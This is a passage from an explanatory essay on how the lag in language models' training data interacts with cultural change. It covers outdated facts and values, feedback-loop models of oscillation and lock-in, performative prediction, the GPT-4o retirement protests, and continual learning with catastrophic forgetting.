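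Some of this drift came from how the text was gathered. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. Thomas and colleagues also found that signs of machine-written text rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, so some of the change a new model has to keep up with comes from the output of earlier models.

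Newer material isn't always harder for models. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse on recent papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on recent articles when answering questions about news. All the test material predated the models' cutoff, so these trends probably reflect the material more than missing training data.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that making models larger doesn't solve the problem by itself, and that further pretraining on newer text recovers only part of the loss. In a medical example from *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), models often gave outdated verdicts on treatments because older literature dominated their training data.

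New words provide a more direct test. Korean speakers made *gapbunssa*, meaning a sudden awkward silence, by keeping one syllable from each of three words. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated them and tested 21 models on them. The table gives averages for the 13 commercial models.

| Task | Words from before the model's cutoff | Words from after it |
|---|---|---|
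| Define the word on its own | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define it after seeing it in one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the right word for a gap, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

Models can therefore often understand a new word in context even when they can't define it. They also know few of the newest words that their training data could have included. Kim and colleagues compared five models year by year, and each defined only 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year.

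A model can also learn a new fact and not use it. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the right new province for at least half of the old addresses when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed. But when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%. The models may have defaulted to the old provinces because those appear in decades of text, while the new ones appear in only a year or so.

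### Outdated values

Outdated information about a province is easy to correct by checking an official list. Outdated values are harder to correct because no list records what a society now thinks, and few users would think to look for one. An outdated value can also affect answers to questions that don't mention it, such as how to word an invitation or what counts as rude.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had four recent models estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. The survey has asked people in many countries about religion, authority, tolerance and similar subjects since the 1980s. To compare the estimates with the real answers, the researchers placed both on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression.

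When a prompt named a country but no year, the models placed the country roughly where the latest survey did. The average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, while a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Daryani and colleagues then identified the survey round closest to each answer. For Gemini, that round was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one, compared with 4.7 years for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude.

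Those lags are weaker evidence than they look. No answer could count as newer than the latest survey, so errors could only make a model seem behind. Each country had three or four survey rounds, and choosing among them at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 rounds. Claude's average was 0.97 and GPT's was 0.89, with margins of error that reach or nearly reach 1.2. The models also weren't consistently behind the direction of cultural change. Most countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression. Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, which makes them look ahead of that change, but three also placed countries too far towards tradition, which makes them look behind it.

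There is better evidence that models understate change. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the typical model estimate captured only 45–68% of the actual change. Naming the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01 units.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found a similar weakness. GPT-5 estimated how acceptable people in 26 societies found everyday behaviours, now and twenty years earlier. Its estimates of the change correlated only weakly with the survey results (*r* = 0.24). It got the direction of change right 52% of the time, less than the 56% it would have scored by always guessing that norms had loosened. However, the test asked about past norms, so it doesn't show how old the norms in the model's ordinary answers are.

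However, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched the most recent survey round best, at least in the five countries they already represented well. The paper suggests that the people who rate answers during post-training bring in present-day opinions. This would fit the mixed results above, since raters can update a model's opinions on the topics they see, while its other opinions still come from older text.

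*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses the term "democratic lag" for models that reflect past majorities instead of present ones. It focuses on courts, which often have to decide what a reasonable person would do and might ask a model trained before #MeToo or the pandemic. Such a lag would be a defect in a model meant to report public opinion. But a developer may have good reason not to want a model's own conduct to follow every change in majority opinion, so a gap in values isn't always an error, as listing an abolished province would be.

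### How much can the fast layers repair?

Several of these studies also tried to correct the models without changing their weights. In the table, "reasoning" means letting a model work through a question in writing before it answers.

| What was out of date | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Korean words | One sentence using the word | Correct definitions rose from 11.1% to 31.2% |
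| Vietnamese provinces, in models that knew the reform | Today's date in the system prompt, without reasoning | Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68–100% of addresses |
| The same | A recent month in the question, with reasoning | Seven of eight models never gave only the old province |
| Vietnamese places | Old and new documents together | 14–30% outdated answers from small models that didn't know the reform, 0–5% from models that did |
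| A country's values | The year of the latest survey | Almost no change |

Supplying information works best for facts, and even then the result depends on what the model learned in training. A search engine may return pages from both before and after a change, and the model has to choose between them. The models that had already learned about Vietnam's reform chose much better, although they also differed from the others in size and maker. Kim and colleagues likewise found that web search narrowed but did not close the gap on new Korean words.

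*TARDIS* (2025) describes a method partway between prompting and retraining. It adjusts how a model processes newer text using the average difference between the model's internal representations of text from two periods. This improved accuracy by up to 19.2% without retraining.

There is much less evidence about values. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that there has been extensive research on updating models' facts but little on updating their norms. A developer can add a new norm to the system prompt, but only after someone has noticed the change. Giving a model the current year indicates how old its information about a country might be, but not what has changed since.

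### When culture slows down or moves towards the model

Mismatch is the speed of cultural change multiplied by the age of the model's data, so it also shrinks when culture slows down. Suppose use of a phrase falls by 2 per million words each month. A model with 12-month-old data will use it 24 more times per million words than people do. If people keep seeing the phrase in the model's answers and give it up only half as fast, the excess falls to 12. The model would match current writing better in a test, even though it hadn't changed.

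This would be accidental niche construction, since people would be making the culture fit the model. Speakers who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT did the same on a small scale. To distinguish this from real improvement, researchers could test the same weights at two dates and compare heavy and light AI users.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a way for culture to get stuck. A model learns people's beliefs and repeats them back, and people take the answer as independent support for what they already thought. The next model then learns from their increased confidence. In the researchers' mathematical version, *N* − 1 people consult one model. The model gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. The group settles on a false belief if

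(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just over a tenth are enough. The researchers note that trust may fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other outside evidence work in the opposite direction.

They also looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

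The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a clear fall. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed down, but again only two clearly. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

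It is also doubtful that retraining on users' ideas caused the changes, because two of the three switches were between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Kim and colleagues list with a September 2021 cutoff. If all its versions had that cutoff, users' recent ideas could have reached the new versions only through post-training. A new version might also have changed what people asked just by answering differently. Even a real loss of diversity wouldn't show that users had moved closer to the model, because the study didn't measure how close they were.

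In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could slow cultural change by reducing variation. In their simulation, each learner copies the most skilled person they can find. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better by chance, and the next generation copies them. If AI makes learning more accurate but the results more alike, the average learner does better, but exceptional results become rarer.

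The researchers compared light use of AI for advice with heavy use, in which AI produces most of the work. They assumed that light use cuts learning errors by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, and that heavy use halves both. The heavy users were ahead at first, but the light users overtook them after 18 generations of learning. The equations show why. If α is the typical learning error, β is the spread and everyone copies the best of *N* people, the best skill rises in each generation by an average of

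β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

Halving both α and β halves the speed at which culture keeps improving. If the parts of culture a model has to match also slowed by half, an ageing model would fall behind half as fast.

Individuals do better with heavy AI use, so in the simulation it spreads when anyone can learn from anyone. Light use can win only if people learn mostly within their own groups, which gives groups that keep more variation time to pull ahead. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. They also leave open whether AI could speed up each round of learning enough to make up for the lost variation. AI can also add variation, as it did when Go players built on AlphaGo's moves.

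### When a release makes people's habits out of date

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company temporarily brought the old model back for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Developers can still use a version of the model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. Users described how they had learned the model's quirks, worked out ways of prompting it and built their work around its answers. These habits lost value when the model was replaced, even if the new one was more capable.

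Much of the protest over GPT-4o was about things other than trouble adjusting to a new model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and had cried all morning. Others were angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and put 15% of them under experiences with GPT-4o and about as many under trust in OpenAI. Smaller themes included notice periods and how quickly models are retired. People who post under a protest hashtag are mostly those who object, so these counts don't measure how many users had trouble adjusting.

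How much of this mismatch a developer causes depends on the size of each change as well as on its timing. Suppose every release moves the model by the same distance *J* in the same direction, and people's habits follow with a response time of τ. Once this has gone on for a while, the average gap between habits and model is

average gap = *J*τ/*T*

If τ is two months and releases are six months apart, the average gap is a third of the change made by one release. With monthly releases of the same size, the average gap is twice the change made by one release, because people are still adjusting to earlier releases when the next arrives. If each monthly release makes only a sixth of the change, the gap is the same as with six-monthly releases. Frequent releases therefore keep the data fresher, but they don't make it easier for people to keep up unless the model changes less overall.

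Keeping an old model available spares people from adjusting to a new one, but its training data becomes more outdated. Anyone still using GPT-4o in February 2026 had a model whose newest training text dated from June 2024, about 20 months earlier.

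## Can the lag make models and culture oscillate?

A developer who corrects a model in response to habits that people had months ago could overshoot, as people often do when adjusting an unfamiliar shower. The water takes a few seconds to respond to the tap, so they turn it too far towards hot and then too far back. If people overuse a phrase, the developer may train the next model to avoid it. By the time people have adjusted to that model, they may use the phrase less than they did before chatbots existed, and the developer may then push them back into overusing it.

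Oscillation means repeated overshoot in alternating directions, so a single rise and fall doesn't count. A lag makes oscillation possible, but whether it happens also depends on how strongly models and culture react to each other.

### A minimal model

The model below is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *c* be how far a trait has moved from its human baseline, the level it would have if there were no language models. If people would use a phrase 10 times per million words without language models but now use it 20 times, *c* is +10.

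The weights stay fixed between releases, and culture moves towards a resting point that depends on the deployed model. The loop gain, *k*, is the ratio of that resting point to the deviation, *c*, at the time of release. If *c* is +10 and *k* is 0.5, the new model partly copies the deviation and culture moves towards +5. If *k* is −0.5, the new model counteracts the deviation and culture moves towards −5.

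Culture covers only part of the distance before the next release. With a release interval *T* and a response time τ, that part is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*T*/τ)

so the deviation at the next release is

*c*(next) = *c* + *q*(*kc* − *c*) = [1 − *q*(1 − *k*)]*c*

The number in square brackets is the multiplier per release. When *k* is between 0 and 1, the multiplier is too, so deviations fade smoothly. When *k* is above 1, the multiplier is also above 1, so deviations keep growing. A negative *k* can make the multiplier negative, so that culture has crossed the baseline by the next release. The swings then fade if the multiplier is above −1 and grow if it is below −1.

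Suppose τ is 3 months and *k* is −1.5, a strong correction. A deviation that starts at +10 then develops as follows.

| Releases every | Multiplier | After one, two and three releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | −1.45 | −14.5, +21.1, −30.8 | Growing oscillation |
| 6 months | −1.16 | −11.6, +13.5, −15.7 | Growing oscillation |
| 3 months | −0.58 | −5.8, +3.4, −2.0 | Fading oscillation |
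| 1 month | +0.29 | +2.9, +0.8, +0.2 | Smooth return |

With annual releases, culture has almost reached −15 before the developer measures it again, whereas monthly releases let the developer see the deviation shrinking and weaken the correction in time. For these values of *k* and τ, overshoot begins when releases are more than 1.5 months apart, and the swings grow when the gap exceeds 4.8 months. In reality the swings would stop growing at some point, because a phrase's frequency can't fall below zero, and they would probably settle into a cycle of roughly constant size.

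*q* can't exceed 1, however long the interval, so the multiplier can fall below −1 only if *k* is below −1. Lasting cycles therefore need a correction larger than the deviation that prompted it.

Frequent releases prevent overshoot in this model, but they speed up runaway. With *k* = 1.2 and τ = 3 months, annual releases enlarge a deviation by about 20% in a year, while monthly releases nearly double it. This happens because each new AI model copies a deviation that the previous one has already enlarged.

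### Adding old data

So far each model has responded to culture as it was on release day. Real models learn from older data. To see what that does on its own, suppose the developer updates the weights constantly but always from data of age *L*. Culture then moves towards *k* times the deviation it had *L* months ago:

τ d*c*/d*t* = *kc*(*t* − *L*) − *c*(*t*)

The boundary between fading and growing swings is a steady swing, *c* = cos(ω*t*). Putting this into the equation gives two conditions, ωτ = √(*k*² − 1) and cos(ω*L*) = 1/*k*. For a negative *k*, growing oscillation therefore begins above

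*L* = τ · arccos(−1/|*k*|) / √(*k*² − 1)

With τ = 3 months and *k* = −1.5, that is 6.2 months, and one full swing at the boundary takes about 17 months. The next table compares the two versions for other values of *k*, with τ still at 3 months.

| *k* | Fresh data: swings grow if *T* is above | Constant updating: swings grow if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never | Never |
| −1.1 | 9.1 months | 17.8 months |
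| −1.5 | 4.8 months | 6.2 months |
| −2 | 3.3 months | 3.6 months |
| −3 | 2.1 months | 2.0 months |

Lasting cycles need |*k*| above 1 in both versions, but frequent releases don't guarantee stability in the second version. Monthly releases give a smooth return when the data are fresh. With five-month-old data, they produce swings that fade, and with six-month-old data, the swings slowly grow. The newest text in recent flagship models was two to six months old at release.

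All these thresholds are proportional to τ. If a spoken habit takes 12 months to respond, the data would have to be about 25 months old before the swings grew at *k* = −1.5. For text that people take straight from a model, with a τ of perhaps two weeks, one month would be enough. Oscillation, if it happens at all, is therefore more likely in such text than in speech.

A *k* below −1 is still hard to reach. Even if technology podcasters had gone from using "delve" 44% more than expected to using it at GPT-5's rate, which is about 30% below people's, *k* would have been only about −0.7. Pretraining alone gives a positive *k*, because a model copies what is in its corpus.

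### Fast copying and slow correction

The minimal model leaves out that people copy one another. Biologists have studied a similar situation, in which a majority quickly attracts more members while a slower process works against it. *Coupled fast and slow feedbacks lead to continual evolution* (Wortel, Peters and Stenseth, 2019) gives the example of a species whose members choose between two hosts. Those that choose the more popular host find mates more easily, which is a fast positive feedback. But one of the hosts can evolve defences when many members of the species live on it, which is a slow negative feedback.

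Suppose most of the species lives on the host that can defend itself. The host's defences build up until living there is worse, despite the supply of mates. A few individuals do better on the other host, others benefit from joining them, and the population soon moves across. With few individuals left to resist, the first host loses its defences, and eventually the population moves back. Wortel and colleagues proved that such cycles continue from almost any starting point if mutation and the negative feedback are slow enough compared with population growth. The proof doesn't depend on particular equations, so it covers a wide range of systems.

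Slowness isn't enough in their proof either. At its strongest, the negative feedback must also make the majority's choice a losing one, no matter how large the majority is. This resembles the minimal model's requirement that |*k*| exceed 1.

In a simulation, the species cycled when mutation and the defences were slow, but settled at a fixed mixture when both were 200 times faster. The comparison changed two speeds at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Wortel and colleagues also say they haven't proved that any conditions always lead to stasis. When they gave the species two traits, each with its own slow feedback, the cycles became irregular. A real cycle in language, where thousands of words interact, might therefore be hard to recognise.

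Another of their examples, seasonal flu vaccination, is closer to a model release. Each season's vaccination works against the viruses that were common before, and a new strain can then spread. In language, the fast positive feedback could come from people picking up a phrase from each other, while developers slowly train it out of their models. The cycle would only occur if developers let the phrase return once it had become rare. They might do this without deciding to, if raters stopped penalising it.

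With skill, the slow feedback may instead be the positive one. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models people who choose between working alone and working with AI. Those who rely on AI slowly lose their skill, which makes AI more attractive to them. Their work also becomes less original as more people use AI, which makes AI less attractive. This negative feedback takes effect at once.

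The result was lock-in, in which a population can stay at either low or high AI use under the same conditions. In one case, working alone at full skill was worth 1. As the researchers slowly raised the basic benefit of AI, most people kept working alone until it reached about 0.93, and then adoption jumped. Adoption didn't fall back until they lowered the benefit to about 0.33. When the loss of originality outweighed the loss of skill, the population settled into a mix of working alone and using AI. A loop between people and AI can thus contain both kinds of feedback without oscillating.

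Other recent models also produce cycles only under special conditions, if at all. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* by Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), AI affects people's ability to reason about new problems and their stock of knowledge. A lasting cycle appears in one range of settings, where reasoning builds knowledge but knowledge reduces reasoning. The cycle is between these two human abilities, and AI adjusts much faster than either, so slow model releases don't cause it. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the simulation moves in one direction, towards a stable state with less diversity, as people rely more on AI.

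### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study the loop between a model and its data under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. If a video site predicts that you will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers crowd onto it. Self-fulfilling predictions correspond to a positive *k*, and self-negating ones to a negative *k*.

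The problem is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people would act on an influential economic forecast and so make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. But a forecaster who keeps correcting past errors won't necessarily find that forecast.

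Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave a condition for finding it by retraining, in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. It combines two sensitivities. The first, ε, is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The second, β/γ, limits how far the best-fitting model moves when the data change by one unit. (β and γ describe the shape of the loss, the score that training tries to minimise.) If

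εβ/γ < 1

then repeated retraining approaches a single stable model, and each round shrinks the remaining distance at least by that factor. The product limits the size of one full pass round the loop, so it plays the part of |*k*|. In this theory people respond fully before the developer retrains. That makes *q* equal to 1, and the multiplier in the minimal model is then simply *k*.

Without the condition, retraining can oscillate forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. When the outcome is 1, the developer retrains the model to predict 1. That makes the next outcome 0, so the developer retrains the model to predict 0, and the cycle repeats.

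Another of their examples oscillates even when the model has very little influence on the data. The loss in this example has no curvature, so the best model is always at one extreme or the other. If the data lean even slightly one way, retraining moves the model to the opposite extreme. A developer could create something similar with an all-or-nothing rule, such as banning a phrase whenever it becomes slightly too common and lifting the ban when it becomes slightly too rare. Each correction would be much larger than the deviation that triggered it.

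Many decisions depend on thresholds. For instance, doctors may treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a certain level, so a tiny change in a prediction can cause a jump in the outcome. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a developer can still reach a kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. In the example with 0s and 1s, the developer could switch at random between predicting ½ and predicting slightly less. Half the outcomes would then be 1, and no single prediction would do better on that mixture. But the method needs more deployments as the number of values the developer has to set grows, and a language model has billions of weights. The result also assumes a convex, bowl-shaped loss.

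### When people respond gradually

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) drops the assumption that people respond fully to each model. In one version, a fixed share of the population's behaviour adjusts to the current model each round and the rest stays as it was. Culture moves the same way between releases in the minimal model, where *q* is the share that adjusts.

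They also considered a developer who keeps each model until people's behavior has settled and only then trains the next. In a simulation based on 18,357 people's credit records, they compared this delayed retraining with retraining every round. One group of loan applicants reacted to the latest model, another to the model before it, and a third to the model before that, much as some businesses still use an old version of GPT-4o. Retraining every round always reached stability in fewer rounds. Delayed retraining needed fewer new models when people's reactions were weak or moderate, so it may suit a developer for whom training is expensive.

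Delay is safe in their theory because the loop is weak enough that retraining converges with or without a delay. In the minimal model, waiting for culture to settle makes the multiplier equal to *k*. The swings still fade if *k* is −0.5, but they grow if it is −1.5. Waiting is then the worst thing the developer can do, even though it would give the cleanest measurement of how people respond.

Gradual response can also make runaway easier. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the new data depend on both the old data *d* and the model's prediction θ:

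*d*(next) = 1 + ε*d* + εθ

Each retrained model predicts the latest data, so θ equals *d* and the next prediction is 1 + 2εθ. With ε = 0.4, predictions that start at 1 go to 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and approach 5. With ε = 0.6, they go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. The predictions fail to converge whenever ε is above ½. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence, which ignores the population's memory, would only require ε to be below 1. But the predictions keep moving in the same direction, so a proof that retraining can fail to converge is not enough to show that it can oscillate.

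Several companies retrain at once, and each company's model can change the text that the others learn from. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) represents this as a table of how strongly each model affects itself and the others, and calculates the largest long-run amplification of the whole network. If it is below 1, repeated retraining settles down. At 1 or above, there is no general guarantee that it will. Suppose two companies' models each have a feedback strength of 0.6 on themselves and 0.6 on each other. Each company's own loop is below 1, but the amplification of the pair is 1.2, so a company that measures only its own loop could underestimate the risk.

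### What a small stable signal can do

These results make strong feedback look dangerous, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* gives reasons to expect more stability. Suppose the outcome that a model predicts is partly independent of the model, as when the quality of a video affects how long people watch it. If *s* is this stable signal, α is its strength and *b* is the strength of the model's own influence, retraining gives

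prediction(next) = (α*s* + *b* × prediction) / (1 + δ)

where δ is a penalty that the developer can add to keep predictions small. The predictions converge if |*b*| is below 1 + δ.

If an outcome is 10% quality and 90% the model's own influence, retraining eventually settles on quality without any penalty, but slowly, because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. Reducing the error to about a tenth of its original size takes 22 rounds. With a release every two months, that would be nearly four years, and culture would probably have changed by then.

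When the influence is stronger than 1, the predictions settle only with the help of the penalty. With *b* = −1.5 and no penalty, the errors swing back and forth and grow by half each round. A penalty of δ = 1 means each round multiplies the errors by −0.75 instead, so the swings fade and the predictions settle on a scaled-down version of the signal. Scaling down preserves the order, which is all that matters for ranking videos, but it could be a problem for a chatbot that should use a phrase exactly as often as people would.

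The paper also describes rescaling each model to a fixed size after training, which doesn't require choosing a penalty. This method can overcome positive feedback of any strength, but the proof doesn't cover negative feedback, the kind that causes overshoot.

The stable signal may itself oscillate. If it repeats a regular cycle and the feedback is weak enough, the retrained models settle into a cycle of the same length. Models that oscillate could therefore be following a human fashion, without any instability in the loop between models and people.

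### Did "delve" complete a cycle?

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction and reports that "delve" spiked there too in 2024 and had fallen by 2026. The researchers doubt that writers were avoiding the word and suggest that newer models had stopped producing it. But the conference is annual, so its papers can't show whether the fall began before or after a particular model's release. Geng and Trotta's monthly counts are better suited to that question, and they suggest that people began avoiding the word first.

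Neither explanation describes an oscillation. If newer models caused the fall in "delve", developers made one correction, which could be the first half of a cycle. If the apparent drop below the baseline in recent podcasts is real, it would fit an overshoot. A cycle would require the word to come back and fall again. The later rise of "rather than" doesn't count as its return, because that is a different phrase with its own baseline.

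If people avoided the word, the model's lag may have had nothing to do with the fall. Fashions in clothes and names also rise and fall, often because people lose interest in something once too many others have it. *The hipster effect* (Touboul, 2014) shows how such avoidance can produce repeated cycles without AI. In Touboul's model, each person has one of two styles. Conformists prefer the style that seems more common and hipsters prefer the one that seems rarer, but everyone notices changes late. If the hipsters notice too late, they all adopt the style that used to be rare, find that they look alike, and switch back.

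In a population of only hipsters, small deviations from an even split follow the same delay equation as in the minimal model. The hipsters' eagerness to differ replaces |*k*|, and the time they take to notice a trend replaces *L*. Cycles again require a strong enough reaction and a long enough delay. If the population also includes conformists, the two groups' reactions partly cancel. In the simplest version, where everyone sees the same trend after the same delay, a cycle can start only if hipsters outnumber conformists.

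People who avoid a word because it sounds like a chatbot resemble Touboul's hipsters. They could keep switching between two ways of writing even if developers never released another model. Brown and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which a population alternates between two patterns of behaviour while the model stays the same, but exclude it from their analysis.

The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a better candidate for overshoot by a developer, as OpenAI later promised a warmer GPT-5.1. But the company was responding to complaints within a few months, and nobody has shown that users' manners swung in response.

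### Recognising a cycle

A convincing case for oscillation would need monthly data showing the same trait rise and fall at least twice, crossing its baseline with each swing. The models' habits would have to swing too, with each new model correcting against the culture recorded in its training data.

The timing would also help. In the version with fresh data, culture crosses the baseline at every release once the swings are lasting, so a full cycle takes two release intervals. With constant updating, a cycle takes two to four times the data lag. If *L* is four months, a cycle takes 8 to 16 months, and researchers would need up to 32 months of data to see two of them. Yearly data would miss most such cycles.

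The timing of an ordinary fashion should not change when developers change their release schedules. If *L* fell from six months to two and the swings became shorter, the models' lag would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also compare two groups that use different companies' models. Swings caused by releases should follow each company's release dates, whereas a fashion should spread through both groups and also appear among people who hardly use AI.

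### Can anyone measure *k*?

In principle, three successive measurements are enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that the ratio between two successive changes in a model reveals the strength of the feedback, even if the models never settle. The same trick works in the minimal model. Suppose the deviations at three releases are +10, −5.8 and +3.4. The first change is −15.8 and the second is +9.2, so the multiplier is 9.2/(−15.8), or −0.58. With *T* = 3 months and τ = 3 months, *q* is 0.63, and

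*k* = 1 − (1 + 0.58)/0.63 ≈ −1.5

Researchers wouldn't need to know the baseline, because it cancels out when they subtract one measurement from the next.

The result is fragile, however. If τ is really 6 months, the same three numbers give a *k* of about −3. If a news event adds 5 to the last measurement, the estimate with τ = 3 becomes −2. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* makes the same point about its own method, which no longer isolates the feedback if the stable signal or the model's influence changes between rounds, as both almost certainly do in culture.

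Experiments could measure the two halves of the loop separately. A developer could give randomly chosen users models that differ in one writing habit, then measure how much the users' unaided writing changes. Researchers could train two small models on text that differs in the same habit and compare what they write. If people adopt half of a model's deviation, and a new model reproduces 60% of a deviation in its training text, *k* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

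This would work for habits that models copy through pretraining. It would work less well for deliberate corrections, the main way developers could make *k* negative. How strongly a company corrects a phrase depends on who complains and what its staff decide at the time, so *k* may differ with each correction.

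## What would continual learning change?

Continual learning would update a model's weights from new experience during use, instead of leaving them fixed until the next release. The model could then start using a phrase the same day people coined it, and AI, which used to change more slowly than culture, could begin to change faster.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

A developer can release models more often, or train them on fresher data, without continual learning, though people often use the term loosely for anything that keeps a model up to date.

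More frequent releases shorten *T* but don't necessarily bring newer text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to Last Week in AI (2026). Training on fresher data shortens *L*, even if a developer still releases only a few models a year. Updating a model's weights during use brings both *T* and *L* close to zero.

The table applies the earlier formula for the mean age of a model's newest data, *L* + *T*/2.

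| | *T* | *L* | Mean age of the newest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to recent flagship models | 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| More frequent releases only | 1 week | 4 months | 4.1 months |
| Fresher data only | 2 months | 1 week | 1.2 months |
| Weights updated during use | Hours | Hours | Hours |

Even in the last row, most of the information in the model still comes from its old corpus. The live data may also be very narrow, since a thumbs-up shows the developer that someone liked an answer but contains no new slang.

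*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, calls learning during use continual if what the system takes in persists and affects its later behaviour. That definition would include stored memories, but here the term covers only changes to weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that memories and long prompts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If so, developers may have little reason to give up fixed weights.

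### One learning model or millions?

Continual learning could update one set of weights that everyone shares, or a separate set for each user that changes only with that person's use. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that separate weights would mean at least as many models as users. No single set of weights would be the main one, so there would no longer be a model generation in the sense used so far.

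Suppose half of a model's users like long answers and the other half like short ones. A shared model that learns from all of them will settle on a length in between, and both halves may get used to it. Shared weights therefore tend to make people more alike. Models with separate weights will learn each preference and reinforce it, which lets people become less alike.

Separate weights also create millions of small feedback loops. If someone has an odd belief, a shared model will mostly learn from people who don't hold it, but a personal model could learn it from its owner and repeat it back. The belief could keep getting stronger in that one loop without showing up in any national average.

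A developer can give each person separate weights without copying the whole model, by freezing a base model and adding a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens the memory an adapter needs to that of one short iPhone video. Each person's version would still have most of the same habits, because those would come from the shared base.

### Catastrophic forgetting

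Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge or skills when a neural network trains on something new. It happens because the network stores many things in the same weights. Training adjusts those weights to improve performance on the new examples, which can damage the old knowledge unless the developer adds something to protect it.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn, starting with adding numbers and reversing digits. Training on each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones.

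O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested something closer to learning from the news. They taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. After the twentieth, they asked the model questions about the first nineteen. It answered 1% correctly when training had repeated each fact in the same two formats, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples of each fact.

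In a further experiment, how well the model remembered an early fact depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught it later ones. After training on ten more facts, it could answer 44–48% of the questions about the early fact if the later training was varied, but only 8–9% if it was repetitive. How they had taught the early fact made no clear difference.

The model also still retained some of what it could no longer use. When it had been taught a fact by repetition and now failed every question about it, the original sentence typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained from training.

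The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. Marek and colleagues had a model generate text resembling its old training data, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting, except when the model had little spare capacity. A small model that had already trained on a very large amount of text could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

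Forgetting may also affect some words more than others. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the weights that produce words, or pieces of words, that are rare in the new data. A change to the training method removed 39–68% of this forgetting. If large models behave the same way, one that learned only from current conversation would first lose the words people had stopped using, and the corpus would no longer serve as a long memory.

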